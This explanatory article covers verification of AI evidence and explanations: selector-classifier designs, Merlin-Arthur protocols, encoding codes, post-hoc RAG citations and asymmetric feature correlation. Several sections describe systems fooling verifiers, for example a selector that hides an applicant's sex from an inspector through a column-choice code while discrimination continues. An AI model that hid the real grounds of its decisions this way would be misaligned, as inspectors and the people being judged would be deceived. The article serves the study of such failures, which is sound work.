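# How dataset structure lets systems pass verification with uninformative evidence

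## Answers, evidence and what a verification score measures

Some AI systems return an answer together with evidence for it. An image classifier may show the part of the picture it took the label from, a text classifier may highlight a few words, and a search assistant may cite a source after each sentence. The evidence lets a person or a second program check the answer without repeating the work. A verification score is any measure of how often a system's answers and evidence pass such a check. The make-up of the dataset can produce a high score even when the evidence does not support the answers and nobody designed the system to deceive. People nonetheless tend to read a high score as a sign that the evidence supports the answers.

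*From Pixels to Perception* (Vandenhirtz and Vogt, 2025) describes an image classifier of this kind, called P2P. It divides a photograph into about 100 patches of similar pixels. One neural network, the selector, receives the whole photograph and gives each patch a probability of staying visible. P2P blacks out the patches that are not selected, and a second network, the classifier, names the object from those that remain. If the classifier's confidence is too low, P2P uncovers more of the photograph until it is high enough. The user gets the label and the masked photograph. On ImageNet-9, a collection of photographs in nine broad classes, P2P kept roughly 30% of the pixels and named the right class 94.42% of the time, compared with 94.45% for an ordinary classifier that received every pixel.

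Vandenhirtz and Vogt also tried an evenly spaced mask, which keeps the same share of pixels regardless of what the picture shows. The classifier scored 93.89% on the masked pictures, a loss of about half a percentage point. Such a mask leaves most of a picture's content recognisable, so the classifier still had plenty of information, but the mask is worthless as an explanation of any particular label.

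### Four kinds of check

The 94.42% is *accuracy from the evidence alone*, the share of answers the classifier gets right when everything outside the evidence is hidden. A graded version compares probabilities. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines sufficiency as the probability of the model's answer given the full input, minus the probability of the same answer given only the evidence. If the two are 0.90 and 0.85, sufficiency is 0.05, and lower values are better. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the answer's probability when the evidence is removed from the input. If the probability drops from 0.90 to 0.30, comprehensiveness is 0.60, and higher values are better.

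These numbers mean little without a comparison. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) tested masks that kept a tenth of the pixels, with the rest filled in by estimation, on a network other than the one that had produced the masks. They retained 53.6% of the target class's probability, compared with 43.9% for random masks.

A different kind of check brings in an adversary. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, borrow the cast of a protocol from complexity theory. Arthur is the classifier. He receives a piece of evidence from one of two selectors and does not know which. Merlin picks evidence that helps Arthur name the right class, and Morgana picks evidence from the same input that should make him name a wrong one. Arthur may also answer "don't know". *Completeness* is how often Arthur answers correctly from Merlin's evidence.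 *Soundness* is how often Morgana fails to make him give the wrong answer, so that "don't know" counts in his favour here. Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Concept Verifier*, write this compactly, with A for Arthur, S for Merlin's evidence, Ŝ for Morgana's, y for the true class and ⊥ for "don't know":

completeness = P[A(S) = y]

soundness = P[A(Ŝ) ∈ {y, ⊥}]

The corresponding error rates are ε_c and ε_s. Wäldchen and colleagues measure each on the class where it is higher. If Arthur recognises 97% of the twos and 95% of the fours from Merlin's evidence, ε_c is 0.05. The two rates should be considered together because an Arthur who always answers "don't know" is perfectly sound but useless. Soundness also depends on the opponent, since a weak Morgana will fail against almost any Arthur.

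Another score, *overlap with human-marked evidence*, compares the system's evidence with what people would have picked. For P2P, this is the share of visible pixels that fall inside a human-drawn outline of the object. It is 69.25% on ImageNet-9, compared with 38.52% for a random mask. For text, DeYoung and colleagues divide the number of words that both the system and the human marked by the number that either marked. If the system marks six words, the human marks eight, and four of these are the same, the ratio is 4/10. This is below the benchmark's threshold of 0.5, so the highlight does not count as a match.

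A system can classify accurately from its evidence even when that evidence barely matches what people highlighted. On movie reviews, one system trained without human highlights scored 0.920 on F1, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, when it classified from its evidence alone. Its F1 for matching the human highlights was only 0.012. Agreement counted word by word was 0.322, so the system had found some of the right words but hardly ever a matching phrase. Even high agreement would not have established that the model relied on those words, as DeYoung and colleagues point out.

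When the evidence is a cited source, another model usually checks whether it entails the answer. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021) formally defines when a statement is attributable to an identified source. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023) automates this kind of check with a natural language inference model, which decides whether one text follows from another. Its citation recall is the share of statements that the cited passages, taken together, fully support. Its citation precision penalizes a passage that cannot support the statement alone and isn't needed for the other passages to support it.

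How far the judging model can be trusted is unsettled. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) compared one such judge with human annotators on five classification tasks and found high agreement, with Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance agreement, between 0.79 and 0.88. But *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) documents disagreement among judges over whether a citation supports a claim. It argues that a majority vote does not help, because each judge applies its own threshold and none has a fixed reference, and proposes anchoring the score to cases with known answers.

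### Precision and mutual information

All four checks score a system's behaviour. A separate quantity, *precision*, measures how much a piece of evidence reveals about the class. A feature is any part of an input that can recur in other inputs, and its precision is the share of data points containing it that belong to the class for which the system offers it as evidence. This is different from citation precision. In an example that Wäldchen and colleagues give from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the pixels that Merlin picked from one "4" recur in 13 images, all of them fours, so their precision is 1.

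*Mutual information* expresses the same thing as a reduction in uncertainty. In the form that Wäldchen and colleagues use, it is the entropy of the class before one knows that the feature is present, minus the entropy afterwards. With two equally common classes the starting entropy is 1 bit, and what remains at precision p is

H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A dataset might contain 500 images of twos and 500 of fours, with two features that each occur in 40 of the 1,000 images. A system offers both features as evidence for "4".

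- Of the 40 images with feature A, 20 are fours. Precision is 0.5, H_b(0.5) = 1, and the mutual information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. Feature A is uninformative: someone who finds it in an image knows no more about the class than before.
- Of the 40 images with feature B, 38 are fours. Precision is 0.95, H_b(0.95) ≈ 0.286, and the mutual information is about 0.71 bits.

The 0.71 bits apply only to images in which feature B is present. Most of the 1,000 images lack it, so knowing whether B is present yields an average of only about 0.03 bits per image. A precision of 0.5 is uninformative here because the two classes are equal in size. If nine images in ten were fours, a feature with precision 0.9 would carry no information.

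A selector's average precision is the expected precision of the evidence it picks from a randomly drawn data point. If this average is high, most of the individual picks must also have high precision. For example, by Markov's inequality, if the average precision is 0.99, then at least 90% of the selector's picks have a precision of 0.9 or more.

Precision can seldom be measured directly because, as Turan and colleagues note, an estimate requires the selected features to recur across inputs. Small patterns in digit images do recur, but a specific patch of a photograph normally occurs only once, so its precision can't be estimated. Scores such as completeness and soundness, by contrast, are attractive because anyone can measure them on a test set.

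### The partial-input baseline

Researchers can also test the dataset itself with a *partial-input baseline*, a model that gets only part of each input, to see whether the label is predictable without the rest. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure: choose which part to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a model from scratch on the reduced training set, and test it on the reduced test set.

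One example uses SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The label records whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Because the label depends on both sentences, a model given only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing, about one in three. It reached 70.10% accuracy, compared with 88.28% for the same kind of model given both sentences.

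A high score from a baseline that sees only part of the input shows that the labels can be predicted in an unintended way. It does not show whether models given the full input predict them that way, as *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) stresses. A low score shows even less. Feng and colleagues point out that it only means the baseline found no pattern it could exploit in the part it received.

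Accuracy from the evidence alone and accuracy after deleting part of the input are calculated in the same way, but people interpret them in opposite ways. When a classifier succeeds on the third of a photograph that a selector uncovers, people credit the evidence, but when a classifier succeeds after an experimenter deletes the first sentence, they blame the dataset. These interpretations differ because of a prior judgement about which part of the input ought to be enough, which neither percentage measures.

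### Three meanings of support

"The evidence supports the answer" can mean that the system *used* the evidence to reach the answer, which researchers call faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the evidence looks to people. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a system that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that says the same. The citation is correct, but the output would be identical if the model had produced the answer from its training and attached a matching document afterwards. They therefore call a citation faithful only if the document both supports the statement and causally affects it. In their experiment, up to 57% of citations lacked this causal link.

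Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment on a smaller model and added a control. The model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then appended four words of that answer to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and ran the question again. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon summary. On one set of Wikipedia questions, this happened for 52 of 371 claims (14.0%), and for none of them when the planted words were absent. The rate was 14.8% and 9.1% on two other Wikipedia sets and 2.9% on web documents. Three search agents trained from the same model with rewards for correct answers did no better. A moved citation is good evidence that word overlap can decide which passage the model cites. It doesn't show which passage the original answer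 drew on, and no test measures that directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, with proxies whose results vary across tasks and models.

"Supports" can also mean that the evidence *predicts the label in this dataset*, which is what precision measures. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept 5% of the pixels in each image of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and trained new networks on those pixels alone. The networks scored between 92% and 95% on test images reduced the same way, within about a percentage point of networks trained on full images. However, an earlier network had chosen the pixels with access to the whole image, so their positions may carry part of the information.

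Four people who tried to classify such remnants got 19.2% right. They could not see a frog or a truck in the pixels, so the pixels lacked a further kind of support, which is that the evidence *bears on the answer in the world*. Carter and colleagues mention a cancer classifier that relied on rulers in the photographs. The rulers predicted the label because dermatologists had put them there when they already suspected cancer, but a ruler has no bearing on whether a lesion is malignant. The Berlin citation can fail in the opposite way, if the document settles the question but the model never used it.

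### From a high score to supporting evidence

Someone who concludes from a high verification score that the evidence supports the answers, in every one of these senses, needs three premises:

1. The system reached the answer from the evidence.
2. Evidence that earns a high score is informative piece by piece.
3. Evidence that is informative in the dataset bears on the answer in the world.

Every dataset property that permits a high score without real support breaks one or more of them.

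Premise 1 fails when the masking leaks, though it seems safe when the classifier receives only the evidence. COMET, an earlier system that Vandenhirtz and Vogt tested, dims the unselected pixels instead of deleting them. It scored 94.12% on ImageNet-9, and 94.27% after they inverted its masks to highlight the *least* important pixels. Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025), in *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, close this leak by removing unselected regions before the second network processes anything. The selector has still seen the whole input, however, and they acknowledge that in designs of this type it can encode the class in its choice of regions. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, the selector shows sea for every boat and sky for every island, although both kinds of picture contain sea and sky.

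Premise 2 depends on the words "piece by piece". Completeness and soundness are rates over many data points, but precision is a property of a single feature, so inferring a feature's precision from these rates requires an argument. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a lower bound on average precision from ε_c and ε_s, but the bound also depends on two other quantities that, according to Turan and colleagues, cannot in general be estimated from data.

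Premise 3 concerns how the dataset relates to everything outside it. Wäldchen and colleagues concede that features with high mutual information need not indicate causes. In census records, for instance, marital status correlates with sex, so Merlin can convey a person's sex to Arthur without showing him the entry for sex. A test set from the same source as the training set cannot expose this failure, because it contains the same correlation.

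## When the choice of evidence gives away the answer

A selector that receives the whole input can work out the class before it picks any evidence, and the classifier can then learn to infer the class from which evidence was picked. This can happen without anyone programming it. If the two networks train together and the only reward is the classifier's accuracy, training reinforces any convention between them that raises accuracy, even if the evidence itself is uninformative.

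### Sea for boats, sky for islands

In the simplest case, from Wäldchen and colleagues, Merlin shows Arthur the sea in pictures of boats and the sky in pictures of islands. Suppose there are 100 pictures of each kind, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Arthur answers "boat" when shown sea and "island" when shown sky, and is right all 200 times. But all 200 pictures contain sea and only 100 show boats, so the precision of sea as evidence for "boat" is 100/200 = 0.5. The precision of sky for "island" is also 0.5, and the presence of either feature in a picture carries 0 bits of information about the class.

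Perfect accuracy and zero information are compatible because they rest on different conditions:

P(boat | the picture contains sea) = 0.5

P(boat | Merlin shows sea) = 1

Only the first line describes the pictures. The second describes Merlin's habit, which Merlin could form only by looking at the parts of the picture that Arthur and the user never see.

A dataset permits this when it has *features common to both classes*. For two classes, Merlin needs two features that Arthur can tell apart and that occur in nearly every input of either class. If 95 of the boat pictures and 95 of the island pictures contain sea, and the same numbers contain sky, completeness is still 0.95 and both precisions are still 0.5. The condition is easy to meet because most photographs have some background, most texts have punctuation, and every row of a table has the same columns.

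Such a code violates premise 2, that each piece of high-scoring evidence is informative on its own. Premise 1 still holds in a narrow sense, because Arthur does answer from the patch he receives, but the system as a whole made the decision when Merlin looked at the full picture.

### Colour words in beer reviews

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the selector-classifier design for text in 2016. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) described a failure they call *degeneration*, in which the selector encodes the label in trivial information such as punctuation or position. In their toy example, the selector shows only the first word of a text from one class and only the last word of a text from the other. This evidence meets the design's only requirements, because it is short and is enough to predict the label.

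To test this in practice, Yu and colleagues trained the 2016 design on passages about the appearance of beers, with a penalty for selecting more than three pieces or more than a fifth of the words. The selector tended to pick colours. From a positive review that praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing", it picked only "dark-brown/black color". Most of these reviews begin with the colour, whether they are positive or negative, and Yu and colleagues conclude that the selector used some colour words to signal "positive" and others to signal "negative". Accuracy on held-out reviews was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a classifier given the full text. Their conclusion is plausible, but it rests on inspecting the selected words. Reviewers may also prefer some colours to others, in which case colour would be weak but real evidence.

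The remedy is to add a second classifier, which receives the words the selector left out. Training rewards the selector when the first classifier succeeds and the second fails. If the selector shows the first classifier only commas, the second receives all the informative words and does well, so the selector loses reward.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a selector that is especially prone to codes because it starts from the label that a full-text classifier has predicted. The selector showed about eight words per review. Without the second classifier in training, accuracy was 87.0% from the evidence and 87.1% from the full text. But a separate classifier trained on the leftover words scored 85.8%, so those words still contained nearly all the sentiment. With the second classifier in training, accuracy fell to 85.3% from the evidence and 73.6% from the leftover words. Accuracy from an empty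 text is 51.3%, so a good deal of sentiment still remained outside the evidence.

On longer reviews that cover several aspects of a beer, the same change raised the share of selected words that people had also marked from 68.37% to 85.67%. Accuracy fell from 87.10% to 86.16%, so anyone choosing between the two systems by accuracy would have picked the one with the worse evidence.

### An adversary that uses the same code

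Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, add an adversary instead. For each class, a helpful selector picks evidence from texts in that class. An adversarial selector is trained to pick passages from texts in the other class that look like evidence for the first. A third network is trained to distinguish the two selectors' choices.

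If every review contains a full stop, the adversary can show one from negative reviews as often as the helpful selector shows one from positive reviews, and the third network can then only guess. But if "excellent" occurs in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones, the adversary can show it in at most 5% of its texts. If both selectors show the word whenever they can, and the classes are equally common, then "excellent" comes from a positive review with probability 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05) ≈ 0.89. The helpful selector therefore does best with informative words, those that are much more frequent in its own class.

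The proof by Chang and colleagues assumes that words occur independently within each class and that the selector picks each word separately. Wäldchen and colleagues object that real features are correlated and depend on context, and that the proof gives no quantitative result for players who play less than optimally. In Chang and colleagues' experiments, their method's evidence matched human annotations better than two rival methods' evidence did on five of six beer and hotel tasks. On beer aroma, it did clearly worse than the 2016 design (F1 of 40.1 against 57.3), possibly because the annotated passages for that task often mix praise with criticism.

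Morgana is an adversary of this kind, and she ends the sea and sky code in four steps. The scores are again based on the assumption that every picture contains both features.

1. Morgana shows Arthur the sky from a boat picture, and he answers "island". She can fool him in this way on every picture, so completeness is 1 and soundness is 0.
2. Training penalises Arthur for these errors, and he begins to answer "don't know" to sea and sky. Soundness rises to 1.
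3. Arthur does not know who sent a patch, so he has to answer "don't know" to Merlin's sea and sky as well. Completeness falls to 0.
4. Merlin switches to features that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the boat itself. Completeness recovers and soundness stays high.

Completeness is 1 both at the start and at the end, so only soundness distinguishes the code from the real evidence. Even high scores on both do not guarantee that the evidence is informative. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset with pictures of fish and fruit in which both scores are high but every feature is uninformative.

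### One pixel is enough

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) study the same problem, which they call *encoding*. They start from the idea that a mask carries information beyond the values it uncovers. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the choice of a single pixel can convey up to log₂ 784 ≈ 9.6 bits, more than the log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits needed to name one of ten digits.

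They prove a general version for a selector and classifier trained together. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and training penalises every feature shown, then the best solution is to show at most one feature. The selector does the classifying and reveals a position that stands for the class, even if the pixel there is black in every image.

Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, an existing method of this type, to show one pixel per digit. Its classifier named 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received whole images. They then gave the same pixels to EVAL-X, a separate classifier trained on images in which each pixel had an independent 50% chance of being hidden. Those masks do not depend on the image, so they contain no code, and EVAL-X could learn only from the visible pixel values. It named 11.4% of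 the digits correctly, close to the roughly 10% expected from guessing. Retraining a classifier on L2X's own masks would not have exposed the problem, because the new classifier could have learned the code too.

The same thing happened with chest X-rays, which L2X sorted into normal hearts and enlarged ones. Accuracy was 75.0% with L2X's own classifier and 54.0% with EVAL-X. The test set had only 300 images, so 54.0% is hard to distinguish from a coin toss. When Jethani and colleagues trained a selector against a classifier that learns from random masks, the digit scores were 93.8% and 86.7%, a far smaller gap. Two radiologists compared four methods on 50 X-rays and, on average, ranked this method first and L2X last.

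*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two encoding methods for movie reviews that EVAL-X failed to flag at some evidence lengths.

Settling such disputes requires a definition of encoding that does not depend on any one test. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, propose one based on conditional dependence. Roughly, an explanation encodes if knowing *which* features the selector chose helps predict the label even when the values of those features are already known. The sea and sky code meets this definition because the chance of a boat is 0.5 given that sea is present, but rises to 1 given that Merlin chose to show the sea. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations that a large language model generated.

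### A code in a clean dataset

A *spurious correlation* is a link in the data between the label and a feature that has no bearing on the answer. Researchers mostly look for such links in the dataset. In *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue that a selector can create one in a dataset that has none. They call a pattern T trivial if it leaves the probability of the label Y unchanged, so that P(Y | T) = P(Y). But the classifier trains on examples produced by a particular selector g, and among those examples P(Y | T, g) can differ from P(Y), as it does for the sea. In one beer review with a positive label for appearance, the standard design selected only a full stop as evidence, though Liu and colleagues say they cherry-picked this case.

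Liu and colleagues' main experiment used reviews of beer aroma. They trained a selector only to pick about 10% of each review, with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A classifier trained on the selected text reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews, close to the accuracy of a classifier trained on the full text. When the full-text classifier was given the same selected text, its accuracy was only about 58%. They infer that the selected text contains little sentiment and that the first classifier had learned trivial patterns.

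The 58% figure may be too low, because the full-text classifier had never trained on fragments. The 95% accuracy did not carry over to the validation reviews, so much of it must be overfitting. A selector that never received the labels cannot set up a code that works on new reviews. The experiment does show that a classifier will fit meaningless patterns if it has nothing better to fit, and joint training then rewards the selector for supplying more of them.

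Liu and colleagues test for such patterns with an attacker that picks words from a review to make the trained classifier give the opposite label. The attacker succeeded very often against the standard design. They then trained the classifier to answer 50/50 to whatever the attacker picked, and the attacker's success rate fell to about 50%. The attacker has Morgana's role, and the 50/50 answer replaces "don't know".

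An obvious worry is that the attacker will find real evidence, since a negative review can contain some praise. Suppose the selector shows a positive phrase in a share a of positive reviews, where the target is 1, and the attacker shows it in a share b of negative reviews, where the target is 0.5. With equally many reviews of each kind, the classifier settles on

(a + 0.5b) / (a + b),

which is at least 0.75 whenever b is no larger than a. Real praise therefore still counts as positive. By the same arithmetic, a full stop that both of them can always show also gets 0.75, so the training does not forbid a code. It makes real evidence pay better, because the attacker finds such evidence less often and the classifier's answer moves closer to 1.

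The fix improved the evidence much more than the accuracy. On hotel reviews about service, the F1 for agreement with human-marked words rose from 33.5 to 47.1, while accuracy fell from 97.5% to 97.0%. On beer reviews about appearance, with about a tenth of the words selected, F1 rose from 48.8 to 57.8 and accuracy from 79.7% to 82.8%. Liu and colleagues used a single random seed for the text experiments, but F1 rose in all twelve comparisons with the standard design.

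### Hiding "sex" in census records

Codes matter most when someone has a reason to hide the real grounds for a decision. Wäldchen and colleagues simulated this with a public census dataset normally used to predict income. They trained Arthur to accept only men, allowed Merlin to send one column per record, and penalised Merlin for sending the "sex" column, which an honest explanation of Arthur's decisions would have to show.

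When training ignored soundness, Merlin avoided the penalty by sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. Every record has both columns, so Arthur could infer the applicant's sex from which one Merlin sent, as in the sea and sky example. Arthur continued to discriminate successfully, but an inspector who saw only the evidence would have thought he was judging applicants by their schooling and hours.

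Wäldchen and colleagues then required a soundness of at least 90%. At the same penalty, Merlin went back to sending "sex". At a much higher penalty, Merlin hid the feature, but Arthur's accuracy fell to 0.45, close to chance, and the discrimination stopped.

This result depends on removing two other columns that correlate strongly with sex, "relationship" and "marital status". When Wäldchen and colleagues left them in, Merlin satisfied the soundness requirement, avoided "sex" and still got 71% of the records right, mostly by sending "relationship". That column is informative about a person's sex rather than a code, so Morgana cannot use it to mislead the verifier, and premise 2 holds. Soundness stops Merlin from inventing signals but not from using proxies already in the data.

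### When one word flips the meaning of another

The leftover-text check of Yu and colleagues assumes that a selector which shows uninformative words must leave the informative ones behind. This fails when the information lies in a combination of words. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with four film reviews. The following set has the structure they describe:

| Review | Class | Evidence shown | Leftover text |
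|---|---|---|---|
| The film was good | positive | good | The film was |
| The film was not bad | positive | The … bad | film was not |
| The film was bad | negative | bad | The film was |
| The film was not good | negative | The … good | film was not |

The word "not" reverses the meaning of "good" and "bad". A review is positive if it contains exactly one of the words "good" and "not", and negative if it contains both or neither. This relation is called exclusive or (XOR). Neither word alone gives any information about the class, because each occurs in one positive and one negative review.

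Whenever a review contains a negation, the selector leaves the "not" out of the evidence and adds "The" instead. "The" is another feature common to both classes, since it occurs in all four reviews, so whether it appears in the evidence depends only on the selector's choice.

- *Accuracy from the evidence is perfect.* "Good" and "The … bad" always mean positive, while "bad" and "The … good" always mean negative.
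- *Every piece of evidence is uninformative.* The combination "The … bad", for instance, occurs in the second review, which is positive, and in the third, which is negative. Its precision is 0.5 and its mutual information with the class is zero. The same holds for the other three.
- *The leftover text is useless.* "The film was" remains once from each class, and so does "film was not". The second classifier can only guess.

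The selector has thus put half of the combination in the evidence and left the other half in the remaining text. Neither half predicts the class without the code.

An adversarial selector can exploit this code to fool the classifier on every review. From "The film was bad", for example, it can show "The … bad", which the classifier labels "positive". Soundness is therefore 0. Informative evidence was available, since "was good", "not bad", "was bad" and "not good" each occur in only one review.

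How often trained systems do this is unknown. Wäldchen and colleagues think XOR-like relations are especially likely in text and possible in images, but they do not claim that a selector will often exploit them. They also note that the uninformative evidence overlaps heavily with informative evidence, and suggest that reformulating the leftover check might repair it.

Jethani and colleagues found a related failure in trained systems, involving features that only determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. A selector can show the scan for some patients and the X-ray for others without ever showing the blood test, because the choice between the two already reveals the blood test's result.

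They tested for this on three established artificial datasets in which such a switch mattered for every data point. L2X included the switch in its evidence for 24.3%, 31.2% and 61.5% of the data points, while the selector trained against random masks always included it. The omission was hard to detect from accuracy. On the first dataset, INVASE, another jointly trained method, left the switch out for most data points and still scored 71.3%, slightly above the selector's 70.1%. Under EVAL-X, INVASE scored 66.8% and the selector 68.6%.

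## Asymmetric co-occurrence and the limit it puts on completeness and soundness

Morgana defeats the sea and sky code because she can use it to fool Arthur on every picture. In some datasets, she can use Merlin's evidence to fool Arthur on only a few pictures. Arthur then makes few errors by accepting that evidence, so completeness and soundness both stay high even if every piece of it is uninformative. This can happen when a set of features is spread over many data points in one class and concentrated in a few in the other, which Wäldchen and colleagues call *asymmetric feature correlation* (AFC). They measure it with a number, κ. The larger κ is, the less completeness and soundness guarantee about how informative the evidence is.

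### Fourteen pictures of fish and fruit

The example uses six different fish and six different fruit. Each fish or fruit is a feature, and each selector can show Arthur one feature per picture. Class −1 is "one fish or many fruit", and class +1 is "one fruit or many fish". Merlin and Arthur agree that any fish means −1 and any fruit means +1.

| Pictures | Class | What Merlin can show | Arthur's answer |
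|---|---|---|---|
| Six pictures with one fish each | −1 | that fish | −1, correct |
| One picture with all six fruit | −1 | a fruit | +1, wrong |
| Six pictures with one fruit each | +1 | that fruit | +1, correct |
| One picture with all six fish | +1 | a fish | −1, wrong |

*Completeness is 6/7.* Arthur gets six of the seven pictures in each class right.

A picture with a single fish contains nothing that Morgana could use to suggest a fruit. She can mislead Arthur only on the two crowded pictures, one in each class, so soundness is 6/7. Both error rates, ε_c and ε_s, are therefore 1/7.

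All twelve features have a precision of 1/2, so all are uninformative. Fish 1, for example, occurs in two of the 14 pictures, its own in class −1 and the crowded one in class +1. The same is true of the other eleven features, with the classes reversed for fruit.

Training against Morgana does not fix this. If Arthur answered "don't know" to every fish, she could no longer fool him with the crowded fish picture. But he would also stop classifying the six pictures with a single fish correctly, because Merlin has nothing else to show for them. Arthur would give up six correct answers to avoid one error, whereas with the sea and sky he gave up one for each error he avoided.

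Arthur does well because Merlin shows only one fish from a picture that contains six. If Merlin picks at random from the crowded picture, fish 1 comes up every time from its own picture and one time in six from the crowded one:

P(class −1 | the picture contains fish 1) = 1/2

P(class −1 | Merlin shows fish 1) = 1 / (1 + 1/6) = 6/7

The sea and sky code has a similar gap, but there Merlin creates it by preferring one feature to another. Here he has almost no choice, because twelve pictures contain only one feature each, and in the other two it makes no difference which one he shows. Someone inspecting his choices would therefore find nothing suspicious.

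Adding features raises completeness and soundness without making the evidence more informative. With n fish and n fruit, both scores are n/(n + 1), and every precision is still 1/2. With 99 fish and 99 fruit, there are 200 pictures and both scores are 99%. *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (Wäldchen, 2023) gives a version with four letters and four digits, in which both scores are 4/5.

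At that point, even adding good evidence to the pictures would make little difference. Suppose every picture also had a coloured frame, red for one class and green for the other. If Merlin switched to showing the frame, both scores would rise only from 99% to 100%, so training would reward the switch very little.

### Other uses of an adversary

Wäldchen and colleagues point out that the leftover check of Yu and colleagues, which gives the unselected part of the input to a second classifier, also fails on these data. When Merlin shows the only fish or fruit in a picture, the second classifier receives an empty picture. This happens for twelve pictures, six from each class, and the classifier can only guess. From the two crowded pictures it receives five fish or five fruit, and can learn to identify the class. Its expected accuracy is 8/14, or 57%. With 99 fish and 99 fruit, the accuracy falls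 to 50.5%, so Merlin appears to have left nothing informative behind.

Another design lets both selectors address Arthur on every case, as in a debate. Wäldchen and colleagues construct data on which this design is an even weaker safeguard. Each data point is a pair of numbers. Class −1 contains [1, 2], [3, 4], [5, 6] and so on, and class +1 contains [3, 2], [5, 4], [7, 6] and so on. A feature is a number together with its position in the pair. Every feature except the first and last numbers in the sequence occurs once in each class, so it is uninformative.

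Merlin always shows the smaller number of the pair. Arthur finds the pairs that fit everything he has received and names the class of the largest. For [3, 4], Merlin shows the 3. If Morgana shows the 4, only [3, 4] fits. If she also shows the 3, both [3, 4] and [3, 2] fit, and Arthur chooses [3, 4] because it is larger. He is right whatever she does, and the same holds for every other pair. If he had to judge each number alone, the best strategy would reach only 2/3 on both scores. The guarantees below therefore apply to the case where Arthur receives evidence from one selector at a time.

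### The definition of κ

Let F be any set of features, and let F* be all the data points that contain at least one of them. Let l be one of the two classes and −l the other. For a single feature z in F, define

κ_l(z, F) = P(x contains z | x is in class −l and in F*) / P(x contains z | x is in class l and in F*).

Each of the two probabilities measures how bunched the features are in one class. If all the features in F occur in the same data points, the probability is 1 for each of them. If no two features share a data point, it averages only 1/|F|, where |F| is the number of features in the set. The ratio κ_l(z, F) therefore compares the bunching in the two classes. The dataset's κ is the largest value this comparison can reach:

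κ = max over l, max over F, of E_y [ max over z in F and in y, of κ_l(z, F) ],

where y is a random data point from class l that belongs to F*. Taking l = −1 and letting F be the six fish, the terms are as follows.

1. F* has seven pictures: the six with a single fish, in class −1, and the crowded fish picture, in class +1.
2. The only class +1 picture in F* contains all six fish, so the probability that it contains fish 1 is 1.
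3. One of the six class −1 pictures in F* contains fish 1, so the probability there is 1/6.
4. The ratio κ_l(z, F) is 1 ÷ 1/6 = 6, and it is the same for every fish.
5. The random picture y is one of the six with a single fish. It contains just one feature from F, so the inner maximum is 6 each time, and the average over the six pictures is also 6.
6. The outer maxima look for a worse set or a worse class. Two fish instead of six give a value of 2, and all twelve features together give 1. The six fruit with l = +1 give 6 again. No set can do worse, because κ never exceeds the largest number of features in one data point. So κ = 6.

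When a data point contains several features from F, the inner maximum takes the one with the highest ratio, since Merlin might pick it. The average is over data points rather than features, so that a feature found in very few data points does not get too much weight.

Wäldchen writes the same ratio in counts. Fish 1 occurs in one picture of each class, so its ratio of wrong-class to right-class pictures is 1. As a set, the six fish occur in one wrong-class picture and six right-class pictures, so their ratio is 1/6. Dividing 1 by 1/6 gives κ = 6, which means that a single fish is six times worse as evidence than the set by this measure.

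Completeness and soundness depend on the set. If Morgana finds every opportunity, then in Wäldchen's one-class version, with equally many data points inside and outside the class, the precision of all the features Arthur accepts, taken together, is

1 − ε_s / (1 − ε_c + ε_s).

Here that is 1 − (1/7)/(6/7 + 1/7) = 6/7, which is the probability of class −1 given that the picture contains some fish. But the user receives a particular fish, and the probability of class −1 given that fish is 1/2.

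### The min-max theorem

Wäldchen and colleagues prove one guarantee that does not involve κ. For any Merlin, let ε_M be the share of data points on which Merlin fails to convince Arthur of the right class or Morgana makes him name the wrong one, when Morgana plays perfectly and Arthur plays as well as possible against her:

ε_M = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of P(Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds).

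The *min-max theorem* states that there is a subset D′, covering at least 1 − ε_M of the data, within which Merlin's average precision is 1, meaning that every feature he shows there completely determines the class.

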